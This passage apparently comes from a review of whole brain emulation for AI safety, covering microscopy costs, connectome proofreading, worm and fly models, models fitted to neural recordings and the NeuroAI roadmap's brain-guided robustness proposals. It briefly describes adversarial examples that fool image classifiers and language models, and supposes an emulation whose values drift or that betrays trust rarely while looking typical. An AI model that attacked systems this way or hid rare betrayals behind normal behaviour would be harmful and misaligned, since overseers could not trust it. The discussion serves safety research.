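A microscope-year is the amount of imaging that one microscope does by running without a break for a year. Image size is measured in voxels, which are three-dimensional pixels. With voxels 10 nanometres across, a cubic millimetre of brain contains 10¹⁵ of them, and a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10¹⁷. The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once and, allowing for pauses, sustain 100 to 200 million voxels a second. At the higher speed, one microscope would need

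5 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (2 × 10⁸ per second) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 80 years.

Twenty microscopes would therefore take four years. This is a projection by Zanichelli and colleagues, since nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain at this resolution. A human brain, at about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, is 2,400 times as large:

80 × 2,400 ≈ 190,000 microscope-years.

At the lower speed the figure doubles.

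*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* makes the same calculation for expansion microscopy. The LICONN team imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would image about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year and take about 900,000 years to image a human brain. But the team used standard laboratory optics, which capture 17 million voxels a second. A faster design called ExA-SPIM captures 946 million, about 56 times as many, which would reduce the total to roughly 16,000 microscope-years.

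The last figure depends on equipment that nobody has built. ExA-SPIM reached its speed at a resolution of 250 nanometres sideways and 750 in depth, which is much too coarse for tracing dense wiring. Engineers would have to keep that speed while imaging tissue expanded to about 4,000 times its original volume. Extra staining rounds would also add imaging time. If a human scan needed five full passes to capture enough proteins, it would take 80,000 microscope-years instead of 16,000.

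| | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy |
|---|---|---|
| How it makes synapses visible | Electrons image tissue stained with heavy metals | Light images tissue swollen in a gel |
| What it reveals about molecules | Very little; one or two labelled proteins per section | Four to six proteins per pass, about twenty over several rounds |
| Price of one microscope | $0.5–10 million | A few hundred thousand dollars |
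| Microscope-years for a human brain | About 190,000 | About 900,000 now, or 16,000 with faster optics |

Cost also favours expansion microscopy. The memo estimates that scanning one human brain would cost around $100 billion with electron microscopes and $4 billion with optimised expansion microscopes. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, but they explain why many people in the field now expect to use light microscopy for large brains. Electron microscopy remains the safer choice for a fly brain because it has already worked on one.

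### Tracing and proofreading

The microscopes produce a stack of images. Software aligns them and then labels each voxel with the neuron it belongs to, producing a three-dimensional shape for each cell and a list of its synapses. The software sometimes breaks one neuron into several pieces (a split error) or joins parts of different neurons (a merge error).

Even very rare tracing errors add up, because nerve fibres are so long. A fibre one millimetre long crosses 50,000 sections if each is 20 nanometres thick. If the software loses track of a fibre once in every 100,000 sections on average, it will trace this one correctly with probability (1 − 1/100,000)⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%. A ten-centimetre fibre crosses five million sections, so the software has practically no chance of following it to the end. The same software could therefore do well on a fly brain and badly on a human one.

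People fix the errors by hand, which is called proofreading. The first complete map of an adult fly brain took 33 person-years of it. Mouse neurons are larger and more tangled, and checking even the local branches of one cortical neuron takes about 40 hours. In the cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected. At that pace, a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit working on an alternative, says proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the cost of a mouse connectome made by electron microscopy. It has an interest in the comparison, but other researchers also regard proofreading as the main expense.

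Automation has greatly reduced the cost per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a fully checked neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm connectome and about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish, at 2025 prices. The comparison is between different animals, and the mouse neuron above still costs about $400 in proofreading alone. At $100 each, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025* includes a projection of about $1 per neuron by 2030, or $86 billion in total. One reason for optimism is PATHFINDER, an AI system whose developers report an 84-fold increase in proofreading speed on high-quality images.

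E11 Bio would avoid much of the proofreading by giving each neuron a molecular barcode. Its researchers use viruses to deliver genes for 18 marker proteins, and each neuron produces its own combination. If the trace of a fibre breaks off, software can look for the same combination on the other side of the gap. In mouse tissue, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with this method as with a single-colour one. Schons considers these barcodes and expansion microscopy two of the breakthroughs that make a complete map of a mouse brain realistic.

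Barcoding would be much harder to use on a person. The neurons have to make the proteins while the brain is alive, so a volunteer would need viruses spread through her brain before she died. Current viruses injected into the bloodstream reach only 5% to 20% of brain cells. Expansion microscopy without barcodes avoids this problem, but it leaves more tracing errors for software to fix.

### Translating structure into function

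To run a finished connectome, modellers also need to know how strong each synapse is, how long its signal takes and how readily each neuron fires. Mineault points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that a wiring diagram includes none of these numbers.

Some functional properties of neurons leave visible traces in their structure. In a study of mouse cortex that Zanichelli and colleagues call a landmark, researchers measured the strength of individual synapses and then examined them under an electron microscope. Larger synapses were reliably stronger. If many such relationships hold, a computer model could estimate a neuron's behaviour from its shape and proteins. But training the model requires large sets of neurons whose structure and behaviour are both known, preferably from the same animal, and such data are exceptionally rare.

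Recordings of normal activity cannot fully supply the parameters missing from a brain scan, because many different sets of parameters can produce the same activity. To find out whether one neuron drives another, researchers have to make the first one fire and see how the second responds. They can do this with optogenetics, which makes neurons sensitive to light so that a laser can activate them. Testing every pair in a fly brain would take about 20 billion experiments. Only about 0.01% of the pairs share a synapse, so about two million tests would be enough if neurons without a direct connection have little direct effect on each other. Work on the worm shows that this condition may not hold.

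The problem gets harder as the timescale lengthens. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* distinguishes four processes. Neurons respond to their inputs within milliseconds, and biologists understand this well. Synapses strengthen or weaken briefly, over periods of up to seconds, and more lastingly over minutes or hours. Over days or weeks, the brain grows new synapses and removes old ones. To learn the rules for the slower changes, a researcher would ideally watch the same synapses in a living brain for days, but microscopes that show enough detail work only on dead tissue.

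Researchers could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and destroy them at set times to read their chemical state. By the memo's estimate, a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements they would need. Most existing brain models avoid the issue by keeping their synapses fixed. That might be acceptable for simulating a few minutes of behaviour, but it is a serious flaw in a copy that people would have to trust for years.

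### The worm

*C. elegans* is the classic example of how a map may be of little use without this translation. John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues spent fifteen years on its connectome, tracing fibres through printed photographs with coloured pens. They combined images from several worms, so their map does not describe any individual worm. Later maps of single worms showed that as many as 40% to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two animals of the same age and sex.

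For decades, biologists had measured the electrical behaviour of only a few of the worm's neurons, so they lacked most of the data needed to turn the map into a working model. Many of the worm's neurons release chemicals in smoothly varying amounts instead of firing spikes, so standard spiking models do not fit them. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, produced a simulated worm that can crawl. Its makers had to use data from other species for some of the missing electrical properties, and in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals flow from the nervous system to the body but not back.

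The most advanced successor is BAAIWorm, which a Chinese team released in 2024. It contains detailed models of 136 of the worm's roughly 300 neurons and connects them to a body with 96 muscles. Signals pass in both directions between the network and the body, and the simulated worm zigzags towards food much as a real one does. But the team checked only five of the neuron models against direct electrical recordings and estimated the rest by grouping similar cells. It also adjusted the properties of the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings, so the fitting partly guaranteed a good match. The synapses then stay fixed, and the model does not represent any particular worm.

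The history of worm emulation is strong evidence against the idea that a wiring diagram is most of what an emulation needs. After forty years with the simplest map, researchers have a model that can do little more than crawl towards food, so the steps after mapping deserve at least as much attention as the mapping. This history does not show that emulation is impossible, because few people worked on the problem and the tools for switching individual worm neurons on and off with light arrived only in 2005.

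### The fly

Fruit fly models offer better evidence that wiring matters. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the fly's brain from about 127,400 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. They gave every neuron the same properties. Each one adds up its inputs, gradually forgets them, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The influence of neuron *j* on neuron *i* is

w(i, j) = W × s(j) × n(i, j),

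where n is the number of synapses from *j* to *i*, and s is +1 if *j* excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them. W is a single constant for the whole brain. The team chose it so that switching on the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would produce about 80% of the maximum firing in a neuron that helps extend its mouthparts.

With no other fitting, the model's predictions were correct in 91% of 164 comparisons with experiments, mostly about feeding and grooming. For example, when researchers silenced or activated particular neurons in real flies, the effects generally matched those in the model. The result is impressive for such crude assumptions, but the test is narrow because feeding and grooming involve fairly direct paths from the senses to the muscles. Unlike a living fly's neurons, the model's are silent until someone stimulates them. The model also leaves out gap junctions and treats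 chemicals such as dopamine as simple excitation. It includes about 92% of the brain's neurons, which is enough to count as a whole brain under the 2025 report's September definition but not under the web edition's.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, connected a model of this kind to a simulated body. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model's 139,255 neurons make the virtual fly walk, groom its antennae and turn, but it cannot form memories. Zanichelli and colleagues disclose that Shiu holds equity in Eon. Nexithon Technologies gives the fly a "behavior accuracy" of 91%. Shiu's team obtained the same figure in 2024 without a body, so it probably describes that earlier work, not how well the virtual fly moves.

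The neuron count matches the map of the fly's brain alone, which leaves out the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The nerve cord turns the brain's commands into leg movements, so Eon must have supplied that part by other means. Some of the lifelike walking may come from that substitute rather than from the emulated brain.

A more complete map is now available. In September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a connectome of about 166,000 neurons, covering a male fly's brain and nerve cord, from Google, the research centre HHMI Janelia and their partners. Hobbyists soon posted videos of virtual flies playing the rhythm game Beat Saber and the shooter Doom.

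Mineault examined these demonstrations and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The creator of the Beat Saber fly said it had learned one song, could not handle others and made little use of what it saw. Other projects added a flexible learning program on top of the connectome, and that program could probably have learned the task even with different wiring. Mineault thinks getting an intact connectome to run the full loop from sensation to movement is still a research problem. But he thinks the nerve cord could make a big difference, since modellers can now link the brain to a body through the fly's own wiring.

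### Glia and signals outside synapses

At the 2023 workshop, Jolivet and Bentley argued that a map of neurons and synapses would miss the contribution of glial cells and of signals that do not pass through synapses. The worm provides the best test of the second objection. Randi and colleagues used optogenetics to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs. The signals often took paths that the wiring did not predict. Much of the difference came from neuropeptides, small proteins that neurons release into the surrounding fluid and that can affect cells the neurons do not touch. Some act within seconds, so modellers cannot dismiss them all as slow background influences.

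The worm may rely on such signals more than other animals do, since its genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides and it has only 300 neurons. The fly model succeeded without them, which suggests that direct wiring is enough for some quick reflexes. It may not be enough for mood, motivation or attention, which neuropeptides and related chemicals influence in mammals. The safety argument depends on preserving similar traits, because a copied person who could still speak and reason but had lost her patience or her concern for others would be a poor overseer.

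The evidence on glia is weaker. When researchers reactivated neurons that stored a frightening memory in mice, the activity of nearby astrocytes changed too. This is consistent with Jolivet's view that glia contribute to computation, but the astrocytes may only have been responding to the neurons, without affecting the memory. Zanichelli and colleagues treat the importance of both glia and chemical signals as unresolved. Expansion microscopy could also record where many of the relevant receptors are, but a scan would still not show when the chemicals are released or how far they spread.

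### Validation and the case for small brains

The last step is to run the model and compare it with the animal. Computing hardware is less of an obstacle than data, although memory and the links between processors become a problem for mammalian brains. Deciding what to compare is harder. Researchers can test how well a model predicts neural activity that was not in its training data. ZAPBench, for example, gives a model ten seconds of a zebrafish's brain activity and tests its prediction of the next thirty. Researchers can also put the model in a virtual body and see whether it behaves like the animal, or silence the same neurons in both and check whether the effects match. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, and the field has no agreed standard.

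Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with worms, larval zebrafish and flies. In these animals, researchers could collect activity, wiring and molecular data from the same individual and build as detailed a model as possible. They could then remove gap junctions, neuropeptides or glia from the model one at a time to see which are necessary. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that emulating a brain with under a million neurons would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and could be done within the decade.

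The advice makes scientific sense, and following it would settle some of the arguments about what a scan must include. For mammals, though, it depends on applying what researchers learn from small brains. Light scatters too much in a mouse's brain for anyone to film all its neurons at once, so modellers would have to infer most of the activity from structure, using rules worked out in other species. This could be difficult because, as Mineault notes, fly brains are much alike and their wiring largely determines what they do, whereas learning shapes much of what a mammal's cortex does. Rules that work in a fly may need a lot of adjustment before they work in a human brain, and there are very few human recordings to adjust them with.

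## Emulation learned from recordings and behaviour

The low-fidelity route fits a model to recorded activity and behaviour, which avoids slicing up a brain, tracing its wiring and working out what each synapse does. But the model then does not copy the brain's wiring, and a copy of the wiring is the best reason to expect an emulation to behave like the original in situations nobody has recorded.

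### Learning to predict a brain

The training resembles that of a language model. Researchers divide a recording into short time steps. Let x(t) be everything they measured at step t, such as the activity of several thousand neurons and the position of the limbs, and let s(t) be what the animal saw and heard. The model estimates

P(x(t+1) | x(t), x(t−1), …, s(t), s(t−1), …),

which is the probability of each possible next state given the recent past. If the model gives the true next state a low probability, the training program adjusts its parameters. Once the predictions are good enough, researchers can let the model run by itself, using each prediction as part of the past for the next one. They can then connect the predicted movements to a simulated body and see what it does in conditions that the recordings did not cover.

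A scan of neurons' connections reveals little about how the neurons behave. Recordings show that behaviour but not the connections that cause it. Recording has the practical advantage that the subject survives, so researchers can return for more data or check a prediction the next day.

A model fitted only to recordings does not meet the minimum standard that Zanichelli and colleagues set for an emulation, because that standard requires an accurate map of the synapses, no matter how well the model predicts.

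### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

Foresight Institute's *Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads* (2023) describes an unfunded project from the 2023 workshop that would have started without brain recordings. Researchers would capture a mouse's whole life on video and audio, then infer an artificial neural network that would have behaved as the mouse did. To narrow the search, they would first learn general constraints on how such a network should be organised and wired. They would test the model by giving it and the two-year-old mouse new tasks and comparing their reactions, and would scan the mouse's connectome to check that the two were functionally equivalent. The group estimated the cost at around $10 million.

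Like a person's diary, a film of a mouse is incomplete, though it holds much more information. It doesn't show anything the mouse learned but never acted on. The brain scan could reveal some of what the film missed, but it would be a weak test of whether the emulation is equivalent to the mouse until researchers can reliably tell what a synapse does from how it looks.

Catalin Mitelut, a neuroscientist at New York University and the University of Basel, wants to record the brain as well. He plans to make long electrical recordings of rodents moving freely in open enclosures, then use them to train a model, built like a language model, to predict both behaviour and neural states. He is particularly interested in spontaneous activity, which occurs without prompting by an experimenter and may explain how an animal decides to act. His *Lo-fi approaches for uploading* describes a multi-year project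 that has filmed rodents' natural behaviour for weeks at a time. It also proposes a Turing test to judge whether a model behaves enough like the animal. His grant from Foresight Institute also covers adversarial attacks, inputs designed to make a behaviour model fail.

Current equipment is not good enough for this work. Mitelut (2024), in *A blueprint for advancing neurethological research platforms*, calls for better recording systems and more stimulating surroundings for the animals. Netholabs, a British start-up, is automating the collection of such data and hopes to learn how emulation quality improves with the amount of data recorded.

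At the 2024 workshop, Aurelia Song of Nectome suggested building emulations from foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. One version would use only functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, and would treat the brain images as a video to predict. Another would model the connectome. Song expected a combination to be the most accurate, and pointed to the success of foundation models in weather forecasting. That success is only partly encouraging, because forecasters restart their models from fresh measurements every day, while an emulated person would have to run for years after the last measurement of their brain.

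Mineault thought there might already be nearly enough data to train such models. According to Rao, he estimated that about a million hours of neural recordings correspond to a trillion tokens, the small units into which developers divide training data. That would put neuroscience within reach of the quantities used for language models. But the amount of information in a token of brain activity varies, and the number of tokens in an hour depends on how many neurons researchers record and how often they sample them.

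### Embodied digital twins

The NeuroAI roadmap describes digital twins, which are models fitted to data from a particular brain, brain area or animal to predict responses to new inputs. Some twins cover only one sense, such as vision. An embodied digital twin models the brain and body together at a coarse level and acts in a virtual world. Mineault and colleagues take its formal goal from Sandberg and Bostrom. Given the state of the brain and body at time T₀, the twin should predict their state at every later time to within some error ε.

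By a 2024 count, open archives held about 100,000 hours of neural data, a tenth of the million hours in Mineault's estimate. The largest share came from electrodes inside the skulls of people with epilepsy, whom doctors often monitor continuously for a week. Recordings of single neurons in animals totalled about 3.3 million neuron-hours (one neuron-hour is one neuron recorded for one hour). Ten datasets, mostly from zebrafish and mice, made up more than 94% of that total, so the recordings covered a much narrower range of brains and situations than the total suggests.

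Several studies have found that the performance of these models grows with the logarithm of the amount of data N:

performance ≈ a + b log N.

Each doubling of the data improves the models by the same amount. The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has doubled about every 1.6 years with imaging but only every 5.2 years with electrodes. If these trends continue, models of animal brains will improve much faster than models of human brains, because single-neuron recordings in humans depend on electrodes.

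Researchers may not need to record every neuron, since many of them vary together. Mineault and colleagues estimated how many independent patterns it takes to describe the activity that experimenters could reliably measure. Their estimates were about 30 for the worm, hundreds for the larval zebrafish, and between 10,000 and a million for the mouse, still far fewer than its neurons. These figures depend on what the animals were doing. A recording of ordinary behaviour would miss a pattern that appears only in an emergency, or when an animal has to choose between its own safety and its young.

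The twin also needs a body, because an animal's movements change what it senses next. Modellers have built virtual bodies for species from worms to humans, and can use tracking software to transfer a real animal's movements to its virtual body. Vision is fairly easy to imitate with a virtual camera, but smell and the touch of a mouse's whiskers are much harder. Sensory errors can accumulate, since a slightly wrong movement leads to a slightly wrong view, which may cause a worse movement.

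### Prediction and causes

A model can predict brain activity well without capturing what causes it. Suppose neuron C makes neurons A and B fire, but no electrode has recorded C. The model will learn that activity in A predicts activity in B, and its predictions will be right as long as C behaves as usual. If a researcher then silences A, the model will wrongly predict that B falls quiet too.

The remedy is to intervene, as researchers have begun to do by stimulating the worm's neurons one at a time. Mineault and colleagues consider this promising but very hard to extend to larger animals. They also compare digital twins to self-driving cars, which can fail in dangerous situations that were too rare in their training data. They suggest more training in the virtual world, including reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for succeeding at a task.

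It is also hard to say when a twin is good enough. Over short periods, researchers can measure the average error in its predictions of limb positions or neural activity. Over longer periods, even an excellent model would fail this test because of chaos. Mineault and colleagues compare the problem to meteorology, where forecasters can describe the climate but can't predict the weather on a particular day next year. A twin could likewise reproduce the animal's typical range of activity and behaviour without matching it moment by moment.

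Neuroscientist Anthony Zador and colleagues proposed the embodied Turing test, which the twin passes if observers cannot tell the virtual animal from a real one across a range of environments. The roadmap adds tests of whether the twin learns, forgets and transfers skills as the animal does. For safety, though, typical behaviour is the wrong thing to check, because a model of a trustworthy person could betray a trust once in ten thousand opportunities and still match that person's typical behaviour almost exactly.

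Behavioural tests also cannot show whether the model works the way the brain does. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, therefore propose comparing internal activity as well. Their test measures the distance between the recorded activity of pairs of animals under the same conditions, and the distance between the model's activity and each animal's. For the model to pass, a statistical test must find no systematic difference between the two sets of distances, and the model must pass a behavioural test of the same kind.

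On some measures, models of visual areas in macaques and mice reach about 90% of the similarity found between one animal and another. In an area of the primate frontal cortex, the best models fall far short of that. This is discouraging for attempts to copy a person's judgement, which depends heavily on the frontal lobes. The test is also too lenient for an emulation of a particular person, because a model would pass if it differed from that person no more than another person does, and the other person may have quite different values.

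### The models of 2026

In *OmniMouse*, Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) trained a neural foundation model on recordings of more than 2.3 million neurons from the visual cortex of 73 mice. The mice ran on a wheel with their heads held still and watched films, photographs and moving patterns, while a microscope recorded calcium signals 6 to 14 times a second. The recordings also included running speed and the position and size of the pupil.

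The data came to more than 150 billion tokens, each a single measurement of one neuron. At those sampling rates, this is about 3 to 7 million neuron-hours, at least as much as Mineault and colleagues found in all the open archives two years earlier. An hour of recording would have produced roughly 150 to 360 million tokens, compared with a million in Mineault's estimate, so a token count alone is a poor measure of how close the field is to having enough data.

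The team hid the last second of activity from 3,072 neurons and trained the model to predict it. They varied the model's other inputs, using 119 combinations of earlier activity, other neurons' activity, the film and the mouse's behaviour, so that one model could handle several tasks. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured activity for a version with 80 million parameters. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, but random variation in neural activity makes that unattainable.

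| What the model predicts, and from what | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One second of neural activity, from the second before | 0.25 |
| The same, with the film added | 0.34 |
| Neural activity, from 256 other neurons | 0.29 |
| The same, with the film added | 0.37 |
| Pupil position, from neural activity | 0.80 |
| Running speed, from neural activity | 0.75 |

These are strong results by the standards of the field. Given the same data as an earlier specialised model, a smaller version scored 0.18 on the first task, compared with 0.12 for the earlier model. But a correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in activity, and the forecast covers one second in one part of the brain. Reading a mouse's running speed from its brain is also much easier than producing the brain activity that makes it run. The team tested the model on new recordings, but from mice that were also in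 its training data.

Performance improved as models grew to 80 million parameters and then levelled off, which Willeke and colleagues attribute to a shortage of data. More data did help, but slowly. The forecasting score of a five-million-parameter version rose from 0.18 to 0.22 when the number of recording sessions increased from 8 to 323. The team hopes that richer data might bring sudden new abilities, as has happened with language models, but the results do not yet show this.

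*iBrain* (2026) points to a similar limit. The model was trained on up to 7,160 hours of recordings, half from electrodes inside the skull and half from the spikes of individual neurons. Increasing the data from 500 hours to the full amount raised the share of variation explained from 88.2% to 91.4% on one standard test and from 88.7% to 90.3% on another, with smaller gains after 2,000 hours. The paper suggests that long recordings of the same subjects doing the same things are repetitive, and recommends more varied subjects and tasks. If this is right, a million hours from sleeping hospital patients would be much less useful than one would expect from the amount of data.

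Emulation also requires models that transfer to new brains and can generate behaviour. *BrainWideBench* (2026) tests transfer by training models on 126 mice and evaluating them on 13 others, but describes whether large-scale training can find computations that brains share as an open question. *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* (2026) observes that most neural foundation models decode behaviour or help with diagnosis, and that few are built to generate an animal's natural behaviour. The best current models are therefore components for a low-fidelity emulation that nobody has yet assembled.

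### When training replaces copying

The main objection to this route is that two models could behave the same in every recorded situation but quite differently elsewhere, with no basis in the recordings for choosing between them. This would remain a problem even with far better data, because training selects whatever parameters give a low error on the recorded situations. An emulation built from an accurate scan has some protection, because it would respond to a new situation with the same circuits that produced its familiar behaviour. A fitted model has this protection only if its internal workings happen to resemble the brain's.

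Training a model to be competent is also much easier than training it to be human. A program can check whether the model completed a task, but not whether it did so for the reasons a person would have had. As developers fill more gaps by rewarding success, more of the system's abilities come from something other than the copied brain, and there is less reason to expect it to have human values. This is a drawback of the reinforcement learning that Mineault and colleagues suggest for rare situations, which may be where human values matter most.

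Suppose engineers have reproduced the fast electrical signalling in a woman's brain but could not discover how her synapses change with experience. They substitute an artificial learning rule and train it until the emulation learns as quickly as she does. For the first thirty seconds, the emulation behaves just like her because its synapses have hardly changed. The artificial rule then alters them in ways her own brain would not have, and after a month any new habits and loyalties come from that rule. The emulation might still be very capable, and a short conversation would not have revealed the problem.

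There are biological reasons to expect such drift. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* points out that antidepressants alter emotional processing, and that changing one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects how people think. Yet people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The author infers that an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules would probably remain coherent while its personality changed, somewhat as a person's might after long use of a drug. The author is also very sceptical that anyone could infer the right rules from coarse recordings, because these average over thousands or millions of neurons and many different rules would produce the same averages.

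An emulation that could not learn would avoid this kind of drift, but it would not be much use. A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that language models are already a kind of low-fidelity emulation of what people know, and that the important question is whether a system can work out something new. An emulated alignment researcher would have to do that, so it would need a learning rule.

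Mineault and colleagues argue that brain data rules out many of the inhuman solutions that behaviour alone would allow, and that a body, a connectome and causal experiments would narrow the possibilities further, though they say the premise needs careful examination. There is some evidence for it. When researchers trained a network to move a virtual rat's body as real rats move, the network's internal activity came to resemble activity in the rats' own control circuits. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) describes a model of mouse visual cortex that captured information about the types, shapes and connections of neurons. Fitting a model to data can therefore recover some of the brain's internal organisation. But these results concern movement and vision, and no comparable result exists for loyalty, restraint or concern for others.

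A more modest reply is that low-fidelity models can still be useful. Mineault wants to use them for "virtual neuroscience", in which researchers could observe every part of a model, switch parts off and repeat an experiment exactly, with fewer animals and much less delay. This is a good use for an imperfect model if someone checks the important predictions in a real brain, since the model may reflect a correlation rather than a cause. It also avoids the objection, because nobody has to trust the model's values. However, it does not provide the aligned software mind that made emulation attractive for safety.

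The 2024 workshop's idea of using recordings to correct a scan-based emulation answers more of the objection. The scan would set the wiring, so training would adjust only the uncertain parameters and have far fewer ways to go wrong. The correction would work best for errors that appear within the hours or days of the recording. It would mostly miss slow changes in character. It would also miss many faster errors, because electrodes reach only about a hundred of a person's neurons at a time.

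## The NeuroAI roadmap and its selective use of the brain

Both routes to emulation try to reproduce a whole brain, partly because nobody knows which of its features make a person trustworthy. Mineault and colleagues instead want to find the properties that make behaviour safe and build only those into AI. They published their roadmap, *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, in November 2024 and revised it in April 2025.

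The three lead authors, Patrick Mineault, Niccolò Zanichelli and Joanne Peng, worked for the Amaranth Foundation, which funds research on neuroscience and longevity. The other twelve came mostly from universities and research institutes. Vance writes in a Bloomberg profile of the foundation's founder, James Fickel, that he made his fortune in cryptocurrency and has also funded E11 Bio, where co-author Andrew Payne works. The roadmap calls for large investments in recording and mapping brains, so some of its authors could benefit if funders follow the advice. However, its authors plainly report several of their own experiments that weaken its case.

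The roadmap is for neuroscientists who want to work on AI safety and for AI safety funders considering whether to fund neuroscience. In a talk that November, Mineault used the reasoning behind differential technology development to present NeuroAI as a technology that favours defence.

### Three safety problems and eight proposals

The roadmap borrows a framework, introduced by DeepMind in 2018, that divides technical safety into three problems. Robustness means that a system copes with unexpected or hostile inputs, or at least fails gracefully. Specification means that it pursues what people meant, even if their instructions were ambiguous or the training target was flawed. Assurance means that people can check what the system is doing and correct it. The roadmap adds the label "simulation" for attempts to reproduce a human mind, which would affect all three problems.

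Mineault and colleagues evaluate each proposal in four steps. They spell out the idea, ask which risk it would reduce, estimate what data and equipment it needs, and recommend further work. At the second step they prefer ideas that improve safety without greatly increasing an AI system's capabilities.

| Proposal | What it would give AI | Safety problem |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineer sensory systems | Perception that is hard to fool | Robustness |
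| Build embodied digital twins | A model of brain and body fitted to recordings | Simulation |
| Build biophysically detailed models | A model built from connectomes and cell measurements | Simulation |
| Develop better cognitive architectures | Human-like reasoning in separate, checkable parts | Simulation, assurance |
| Fine-tune AI on brain data | Training signals that reflect how people think | Specification, robustness |
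| Build an evolutionary curriculum | Skills learned in the order in which animals evolved them | Specification |
| Infer the brain's loss functions | Goals modelled on biological drives | Specification |
| Use neuroscience methods for interpretability | Better tools for examining networks | Assurance |

The two proposals labelled only "simulation" are the fitted and scan-based routes to emulation. Mineault and colleagues listed seven proposals when they summarised the first version on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Co-author Anthony Zador later added the evolutionary curriculum in a chapter that evaluates his own proposal. Six other co-authors likewise evaluated their own proposal, cognitive architectures. Those two chapters are more confident than the rest and contain fewer measurements.

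### From the visual cortex to an image classifier

The most thoroughly tested proposal concerns vision. In *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, an essay for neuroscientists in The Transmitter, Mineault describes how an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, recognises his chihuahua in a photograph. Adding noise too faint for a person to notice makes the program confidently label the dog a microwave. Attackers can create such altered inputs, called adversarial examples, without access to the program's inner workings, and similar methods work against language models and Go-playing programs.

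One explanation is that a classifier learns any pattern that helps it predict the label, including fragile patterns that mean nothing to people. The best defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate doctored pictures and teach the network to label them correctly. This takes a lot of computing power. According to Mineault and colleagues, the most robust networks on two standard collections of small pictures needed about as much computing to train as the language model GPT-3.5 and still did worse than people.

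People and monkeys are much harder to fool, so their brains may represent pictures in a sturdier way. Transferring that sturdiness to a classifier would take four steps:

1. Researchers show an animal thousands of pictures while recording neurons in its visual cortex.
2. They fit a sensory digital twin, a network that predicts how each neuron will respond to any picture. The twin has a shared core, which converts the picture into a set of features, and a separate readout for each neuron, which weights those features to predict its firing.
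3. They train a classifier to label pictures correctly and also to represent them internally as the twin does.
4. They attack the classifier and count how often it still gives the right label.

In the third step, the training program reduces a combined error,

L = L(label) + β × L(match),

where β sets how much the match with the brain counts. To calculate L(match), researchers can measure how similarly the twin responds to each pair of pictures. They do the same for the classifier and penalise any difference between the two patterns of similarity. A dog and a wolf that look alike to the cortex should then look alike to the classifier.

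How much recording does a good twin need? Mineault and colleagues pooled ten studies and measured the share of each neuron's predictable response that a twin captured. This share, which they call FEVE, grew with recording time t according to

FEVE = σ(a log t + c),

where a and c are fitted constants and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Reaching 80% would take about 3 hours of recording in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, in a macaque. It would take 8 hours in mouse V1, and 26 hours in V4, a later stage of macaque vision. These are best-case estimates, because most of the studies used natural photographs and tested the twins on pictures much like those in their training data.

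A single session with modern probes lasts only three or four hours, which seems too short for V4, but laboratories can share the core, where most of the hard learning happens. When one team trained a core on about 66,000 neurons from eight mice, 16 minutes of recording from a new mouse gave results as good as 76 minutes without the shared core. Mineault and colleagues tentatively conclude that two or three hours per animal should be enough for many visual neurons. However, if the core represents pictures wrongly, more recording from the new animal can't fully make up for the lost accuracy.

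A good twin is only useful here if its robustness transfers. The evidence comes from studies in which researchers used brain data to guide the training or design of an ordinary classifier:

| Brain data | Network and test | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 neurons, mouse V1 | ResNet-18, small grey pictures with random noise | 22.5% |
| 188 neurons, macaque inferior temporal cortex | CORnet-S, weak adversarial attack | 20.9% |
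| 102 neurons, macaque V1 | ResNet-50 with a first stage modelled on V1, strong adversarial attack | 37.1% |
| 458 neurons, macaque V1 | VGG-19, distorted pictures | 9.0% |

The gains are large, especially from so few neurons, but each study compared its network with one that had no special defence. The mouse study used random noise, which is easier to resist than a deliberate attack. In the 188-neuron study, the attacker could change each pixel by only 0.1% of its range, about a thirtieth of what Mineault and colleagues allowed in their tests on small colour photographs.

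Those tests compared the method with adversarial training. The team trained student networks to imitate a teacher, an already robust artificial network that stood in for the brain. In a simple task with one-dimensional digits and little training data, an ordinary student labelled 45% of attacked examples correctly. The figure was 62% for a student that also matched the teacher's internal activity and 68% for one with adversarial training. Combining both methods added at most one percentage point to adversarial training alone. The team estimated that doubling the computing power would give a similar improvement.

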